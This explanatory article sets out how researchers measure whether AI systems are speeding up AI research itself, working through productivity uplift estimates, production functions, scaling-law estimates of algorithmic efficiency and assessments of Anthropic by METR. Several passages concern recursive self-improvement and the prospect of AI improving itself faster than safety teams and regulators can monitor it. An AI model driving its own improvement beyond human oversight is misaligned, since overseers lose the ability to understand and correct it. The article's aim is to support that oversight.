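# Detecting AI-driven acceleration in algorithmic progress and research output

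## What counts as AI-driven acceleration

AI-driven acceleration is an increase in the speed of AI progress caused by AI systems doing part of the research and engineering behind their successors. Researchers look for it in measures tracked over time, including the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the benchmark scores of new models, and the number of papers, discoveries and releases. If AI makes research much faster, at least some of these measures should depart from their earlier trends.

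Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code it merges, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error OpenAI's new models make in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

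METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plotted every public record of discovery it could find in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. Solutions to open mathematics problems rose somewhat. But seven series on optimisation, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model, showed no clear change. METR found this puzzling because AI systems had been improving on the best known results for problems of this kind. People may have spent more on finding security flaws, or AI may be better at finding them than at optimisation. AI companies may also be keeping their own efficiency discoveries secret.

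Writing more code does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert it into research uplift, meaning how much more research a person gets done with AI than without it. Kwa puts the uplift below eight, because coding is only part of the job, and above two, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. Even if AI doubled the amount of research people got done, progress might not be twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

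### The quantities and how to read them

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. For scale, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used up to 10¹⁹ operations to train each of its small experimental models.

Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a team needed 10²⁴ operations last year to reach some score and needs a quarter of that now, the gain is fourfold. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better data can contribute more than better models. Patel and Han found that, at the scale they tested, better data reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 12.0 between 2019 and 2025, while better models reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, thinks the requirement falls by a factor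 of several each year, though published estimates vary enormously.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed forecasters on the likelihood of a threefold acceleration, which it defined in terms of effective compute. Some of them still seemed to have something else in mind, which suggests that people use the word "acceleration" loosely.

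All of this presupposes a way to measure capability, and there are three in common use.

A capability index gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). The fitting procedure assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best reproduce which questions each model answered correctly. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and that chance rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases beyond difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026. Only differences between scores are meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 166 is not 11% more capable than a model at 150. Anthropic keeps its own version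 of the index, the AECI.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by about how long they take a skilled person. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish such tasks in minutes.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is how badly a base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. A base model is one that has gone through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every word that could follow a probability. Suppose "chocolate" gets 5%. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, which is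 3.00. A better model that gave "chocolate" 10% would have a loss of 2.30 there, and one that was certain of it would have a loss of zero. Now do the same for the other words. If the first model gave "really" 10% and "like" 20%, its losses are 2.30, 1.61 and 3.00, and the average, 2.30, is its loss on the sentence. Running the logarithm backwards turns 2.30 into a typical probability of 10% per word. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

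OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a loss on this sample of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in what a model can do.

### Fast, speeding up, and because of AI

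People who say that AI is accelerating AI research often conflate three claims: that progress is fast, that it is speeding up, and that AI is the reason. Each claim needs different evidence. The rate over one period is enough to show that progress is fast. Showing that it is speeding up requires the rates in two periods, measured in the same way. Showing that AI is the reason also requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

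Fast progress is easy to mistake for accelerating progress because many quantities in AI grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by a similar factor each year. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth curves upwards and always seems to have taken off recently. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, it appears as a straight line. The quantity below triples every year for three years and then grows ninefold every year.

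| Year | Growth over the year | Quantity | Logarithm (base 10) | Rise in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 0.00 | – |
| 1 | 3 times | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 times | 9 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3 times | 27 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 9 times | 243 | 2.39 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 9 times | 2,187 | 3.34 | 0.95 |

Progress is steady from year 0 to year 3. The yearly increase goes from 2 to 6 to 18, but the logarithm rises by the same 0.48 each year. Progress accelerates after year 3, when growth goes from threefold to ninefold a year. Growing ninefold is the same as tripling twice, so the slope of the line doubles. The acceleration factor, which is the rate of progress now divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, is therefore 2. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar change in time horizons, from about 3.3-fold growth a year to about tenfold,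 which is also close to a doubling of the slope.

A data series that bends on one scale may not bend on another. Analysts take the logarithm of time horizons because the past data then fall roughly on a line, but they leave index scores as they are. A total can also bend when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate rose, which did not require either company to grow faster.

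AI's causal role is by far the hardest of the three to establish. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these estimates.

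The doubling could be real and still have causes other than AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These are models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the doubling. Anthropic's models show no similar change until late 2025, so the company may just have benefited from reasoning models later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accounts for the growth in compute for experiments and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

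### A jump or a new slope

A series can leave its old trend by jumping to a higher level and then growing at the old rate, or by growing at a new rate. Take an index that starts at 100 and rises 10 points a year. If one unusually good model adds 10 points at the start and the old pace then resumes, the index reaches 120 after a year, the same as if the pace had doubled. After four years, the index is at 150 with the jump and 180 with the doubled pace, compared with 140 on the old trend. A jump puts the series ahead of its old trend by a fixed amount, here one year, while a faster rate keeps widening the lead. A forecast that mistakes one for the other therefore becomes less accurate every year.

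A one-off jump and a steeper trend often come together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. In those three, reasoning models brought both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, built from unusual coding tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed neither, although its record before reasoning models is only about a year long. Anthropic's 2026 data can be read similarly. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found a good fit with a jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

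Some speed-ups last for a few models and then fade. At the stricter standard of 80% success, the LessWrong post on time horizons describes something like stagnation after GPT-4, a quick climb as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and then a return to the earlier slope. Anyone who had measured during the climb would have reported a new trend. If AI assistance with research works as its proponents expect, the speed-up it causes should persist, because each better model would help build the next.

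### Why anyone needs to know

Faster research leaves less time for everything that has to keep up with it. Suppose a safety team needs twelve months to develop a way of monitoring a kind of model. If progress doubles in speed, the models will be as advanced after twelve months as the team expected them to be after twenty-four. AI may also speed up the safety team, but it will do less for a parliament or a regulator, whose pace depends on hearings, negotiation and votes. In some economic models, progress speeds up by much more than that, and METR's summary of its forecasting study mentions many years of progress compressed into months.

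AI companies take this possibility seriously enough to plan for it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits on capability and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) expressed doubts about using loss to measure capability, but agreed that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has crossed. Applying such rules requires being able to tell whether progress has accelerated, and why.

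### The order of the work

A judgement about acceleration goes through six steps, and the order matters because each relies on the one before.

1. Predict the effect. Work out how far a given research uplift should bend the trend. Without a prediction, a flat series is hard to interpret: AI may be of no help, or its help may be too small to see.
2. Choose a measure, preferably before looking at the latest data. It should reach back to a time when AI contributed little, and its target should have stayed the same throughout.
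3. Test the trend. Models always scatter around a line, so the question is whether the newest ones lie further off it than scatter would explain, and whether a jump or a new slope fits them better.
4. Allow for delay. A model that engineers start using in April can affect only the work they do after that, and the results may not reach the public for months. Several more releases may then have to follow before the change stands out from the noise.
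5. Attribute the cause. Compute, spending, staff and training methods have all changed in the same years as AI assistance, and any of them could produce the same bend.
6. Decide. Certainty will probably come too late to be of use, so whoever has to act must settle how much evidence is enough, given what a false alarm would cost and what a missed one would.

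## How much faster progress should become when AI helps with research

If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, the company's models may improve only about one and a half times as fast. Research also takes computing power for experiments, which AI does not multiply. If researchers and computing power carry equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour productivity doubles research output. Larger training runs also account for much of the progress in AI. If they supply half of the growth in effective compute and better algorithms supply the other half, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes total growth 1.5 times as fast.

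The fourfold figure is the approximate median from a March 2026 poll in which 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. The safety organisation Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence, so four is a high starting assumption.

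The meaning of "four times as productive" also matters. Redwood Research imagines a company choosing between its AI tools and a staff that works X times as fast without them, in meetings as well as at their computers. The uplift is the X at which the company would value the two options equally. Having X times as many staff would be worth much less than having staff who work X times as fast. AI's share of a company's code is a poor substitute for measuring uplift, because a company whose AI does 90% of the work is not ten times as fast.

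### From faster coding to more research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Ten hours of work then take 5.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. To make the researcher four times as fast, AI has to help with more than three quarters of the job, for instance by making 90% of it six times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

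Some of the extra speed also goes into work of little value. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but thought the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

An accurate experiment on researchers' productivity is very difficult to run, according to METR (2026). In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) therefore estimates the uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, that people divide their time sensibly, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. The simplest formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

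This is above the limit of 2 from Amdahl's law because that law keeps the mix of tasks fixed. With a fixed mix, the amount of code could at most double, so an eightfold rise means that researchers have changed what they do. If code is useful only alongside other work, researchers would have moved time out of coding. AI must then have made coding more than twenty times as fast for them to write so much in the time left, and the uplift would be about 2.75. If code can replace other work, researchers would have moved time into coding, AI need only have made it about four times as fast, and the uplift would be about 3.07. Kwa's result therefore depends little on whether code complements or replaces other work. This is partly luck, because the difference in coding speedup and the difference in how much a given speedup helps cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by e², or about 7.4.

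The assumption about the value of the code is shakier. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a factor of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Staff may also be building tools that hardly matter, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. On the simplest formula, an uplift above 2 requires useful code to have risen more than fourfold, so the conclusion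 fails if more than half of the new lines are padding or pointless, which outsiders cannot check.

### Researchers and computing power

A company that doubled both its research staff and its computing power for experiments would get roughly twice as much research done. Doubling only one of them achieves less. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of each input into output. A common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

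research = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. With a = 0.5 and unchanged compute, four times the labour gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the research. Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55, which gives about 2.1 times the research. It also finds weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give about 1.5 and 2.6 times. The formula helps explain how Anthropic's staff could report a fourfold gain in March while the company wrote in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

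Cobb-Douglas fixes how well labour can make up for missing compute. A more general formula, the CES function, lets this vary. With equal weights it is:

research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and σ is that elasticity. It measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of labour to compute by about σ per cent. At σ = 0, every experiment takes fixed amounts of both, so extra labour alone adds nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, extra labour helps only up to a ceiling. The table shows how many times more research a company gets from extra labour if its compute stays the same.

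| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 10 | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the CES function and got conflicting estimates. The conflict matters a lot for forecasts of what millions of AI researchers would achieve, but it matters little for an uplift of four, because every elasticity in the table then gives between 1.6 and 2 times as much research.

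### From more research to faster progress

Suppose training compute triples every year and better algorithms also triple efficiency, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If twice as much research makes algorithms improve twice as fast, efficiency triples twice a year and effective compute grows 27-fold. That is three triplings a year where there used to be two, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. The general rule is:

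pace of progress = (algorithms' share × increase in research) + (1 − algorithms' share)

The algorithms' share is the part of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute that comes from better algorithms. The next table changes the example's assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Research | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Example: labour × 4, weight 0.5, share ½ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Labour × 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
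| Labour × 2.83 (Kwa's simplest formula) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Labour × 8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Weight on labour 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Weight on labour 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms' share ⅓ | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms' share ⅔ | 2.0 | 1.7 |

If the weight and the share both vary, the range widens, and a fourfold uplift makes total progress between 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast. Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55 and a share of two thirds, which gives 1.75. To double the total pace, the uplift would have to be ninefold under the example's assumptions, or about 5.3-fold under Redwood Research's. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI. If so, either the uplift there is higher than these estimates, or more of it carries through to total progress than the example assumes.

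The effect on a capability index follows from how scores rise with compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a slope that works out at about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In the example, the trend would steepen from about 14 points a year to about 21, and a model released six months later would be between 3 and 4 points above the old line. (This assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training, which is doubtful.)

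### Ideas get harder to find

The calculation so far gives only the speed of progress just after the uplift begins. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same effort later produces a smaller percentage gain. In many industries, companies have had to keep adding researchers just to maintain steady growth.

A simple version of the model in Cunningham and colleagues shows how this affects a one-off gain. Suppose each unit of research adds a fixed amount to efficiency, regardless of its current level. Research then has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year. Without AI, efficiency goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, so research adds 2, then 6, then 18. If AI permanently doubles the amount of research relative to this path, research adds 4, then 12, then 36.

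| Years after the uplift | Efficiency, old path | Efficiency, research doubled | Pace relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.02 |

Most of the acceleration is gone within a year. Efficiency ends up at twice what it would have been and stays at that multiple. With training compute still tripling every year, this puts total progress about four months ahead of where it would have been. A permanent fourfold gain in productivity therefore appears in the data as a small jump. Progress stays faster only if the gain keeps growing.

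### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The uplift may well keep growing, because better models should be better at research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, the product of three quantities must exceed 1. The first is how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much the ECI rises with efficiency, which is 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. This gain would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, but they have almost no direct evidence of its size.

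They then checked this threshold against recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold between the two models, each point raised it by about 9%. At 15% a point, the uplift would have been more than ninefold. Even 9% is probably too high, because research effort includes compute as well as labour. If fourfold labour only doubled research effort, each point added about 4%.

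Feedback still adds to progress when the product of the three quantities is below the threshold of 1. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.6, so a first gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together, these gains add up to about 2.5 times the first. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which coding agents improved greatly, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration very loose in a July 2026 note of the same name and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could also fade, because AI might be good at improving only some parts of training, and some of those have little room to improve. For example, code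 that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that if AI took over all of the research, better software would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. The fourfold example is far from that scenario because its researchers are still human.

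### Whether compute would stop it

Sceptics expect a shortage of compute to end any such acceleration early, because researchers need more experiments as the easy ideas run out. By one estimate, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today.

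Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers this objection. It argues that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms do not allow more of those. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

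That is Forethought's best argument because it relies on what has already happened. The claim that it is implausible for progress to be capped at less than ten times today's pace depends much more on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would limit progress only after cognitive labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. It still gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware.

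Newer evidence is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessors at Anthropic saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements quickly, then made almost no progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human labour declined much more slowly. The test was narrower than a company's research programme, so it is weak evidence about whole companies, but it does show that fast early progress can be misleading.

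### From a better idea to a released model

Training takes time too. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months and that the gap between such models is one to two years. If research becomes twice as fast but training does not, the whole cycle becomes less than twice as fast. A company can use a twofold gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, but it then cannot use that gain to make the model better.

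Forethought's central estimate is that, once AI does all of the research, efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the length of training runs to keep up takes a sixth doubling, so progress accelerates about 20% more slowly. The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days. In Forethought's spreadsheet model of that case, accounting for training time increases the time until capabilities grow without limit from about 5 months to about 16. Companies can avoid some of the wait through better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, which don't require training from scratch.

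The same steps delay the evidence of a modest speed-up. Suppose researchers get a better AI assistant at the start of January and settle the design of their next large model at the end of June. Pretraining lasts until September, and further training and safety tests last until December. Outsiders first see the result almost a year after the assistant arrived. The speed-up will also look smaller than it was. If the company settled its previous design a year earlier, the researchers had the assistant for half of the time between the two designs. If progress was 1.5 times as fast during those six months, the average over the year is 1.25 times the earlier rate.

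A new model's score reflects the help its developers got from older models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview used this point to play down the risk, arguing that even if AI had steepened the trend, Mythos would not be the model responsible. Redwood Research thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, Mythos should speed it up even more, and the effect would appear only in later models.

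## Estimating algorithmic efficiency and its margin of error

How much a research uplift speeds up total progress depends partly on how fast algorithms were already improving. To measure that rate directly, a company would have to rebuild one of today's leading models with last year's methods and see how much more compute it needed, and no company has a reason to pay for that. Researchers instead infer the rate from existing models or from experiments on very small ones. Their central estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

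Some researchers report a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, while others report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. The yearly gain is 2^(12 / halving time), so a halving time of 8 months means a yearly gain of 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold.

### A scaling law with a term for time

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training data:

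loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to real models.

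To measure progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let both kinds of extra loss shrink with time t, in years:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s × t)

The rates r and s capture whatever made newer models better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. If doubling the training data cuts the data term by 7%, and a year of progress also cuts it by 7%, then a year of progress is equivalent to doubling the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the gains for size and data multiply. If a year of progress is equivalent to twice the data and 1.4 times the parameters, it is equivalent to 2.8 times the compute.

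"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, two drawn from Wikipedia plus the older Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the information the paper's formula needs. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, because near-duplicates would have made the result look more certain than it was. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months. By the paper's calculation, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although nothing in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

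The main difficulty is that models became larger over the same years in which methods improved, so it is hard to separate the two contributions statistically. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the estimate is biased when this assumption is false. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they train smaller models than their rivals, the estimate is too high. In a simulation described in *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, the error reached a factor of 4 in either direction. Whitfill also found weak evidence that the published estimate is 9 times too high.

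### Two margins of error for one result

The preprint of the 2024 paper gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, while the conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. This looks odd, because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

Most of the difference comes from which estimates the researchers chose to report. They tried about 90 variants of their formula. Some allowed progress only in the use of data, and others gave each set of test text its own constants. The preprint's headline interval comes from their preferred variant alone, which gave a halving time of 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3). For the conference version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled the estimates from many variants and got 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5). They call this range a 95% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the abstract. The preprint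 also includes a pooled estimate from the ten best variants, with a similarly wide interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence, attributes the wider interval to updated data, but that can explain only a small part of the widening. On the updated data, the preferred variant alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

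The narrow interval therefore holds only if the researchers picked the right formula, while the wide one allows for the possibility that they did not. In yearly gains, the narrow interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold and the wide one from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The wide interval better reflects the uncertainty, since the preferred variant predicted held-out models only about as well as several others did. However, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times at the wide interval's fast end.

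### From capability scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles misses much of what has improved since 2023, including everything that companies do to a model after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a capability index instead, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

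capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute. The offset b measures how capable a model is for its compute, and it rises over time as methods improve.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes that share the same methods and data, so that only compute differs. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln(compute) from the score of each leading model. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce the same rise, ln(compute) would have to increase by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, so better methods were worth about a sixfold (e^1.77) increase in compute every year. Leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, and methods accounted for a little over half of that.

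The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to methods, and because it makes each point of b equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Across the three generations, the possible gains range from none to 50-fold a year.

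Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. The main estimate follows the most capable models of each period. Following the models with the best methods for their compute instead gives a ninefold gain. The main estimate also excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, and including them gives a gain of about fivefold. All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the most important savings grow with the size of the run.

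### From falling prices

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, but they publish what they charge for running it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used these prices to estimate how quickly models become cheaper to run. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still cost more per answer. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of the total cost while holding the benchmark score fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

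Algorithms don't explain all of this fall in price, because chips also became cheaper and companies may have cut their profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues dealt with margins by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. The price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year. The same chip performance also costs about 30% less each year, and 4.6 × 0.7 leaves a 3.2-fold yearly improvement from algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A benchmark of competition mathematics gave almost the same figure, 3.3.

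These results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA score rose slightly. They suggest that the other models were built for different goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but selecting models that beat their predecessors also makes the data more likely to show a rapid fall in cost.

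The price of running a model of a given capability can fall without anyone discovering a better method. A company can train a small model for much longer than usual, which makes it as good as a larger one and cheaper to run, but uses more training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a rough exchange rate in which using ten times less compute to run a model requires ten to a hundred times more compute to train it.

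This makes the agreement between some well-known figures less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (a halving time of 6 months), and the threefold gain from prices (7½ months). The 8-month figure applies to training a model to predict text and the 7½-month figure to running a finished one, so neither confirms the other.

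### Catching up with an existing model

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author, Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, rounded to 60 in the title. The median line gives a 16-fold fall.

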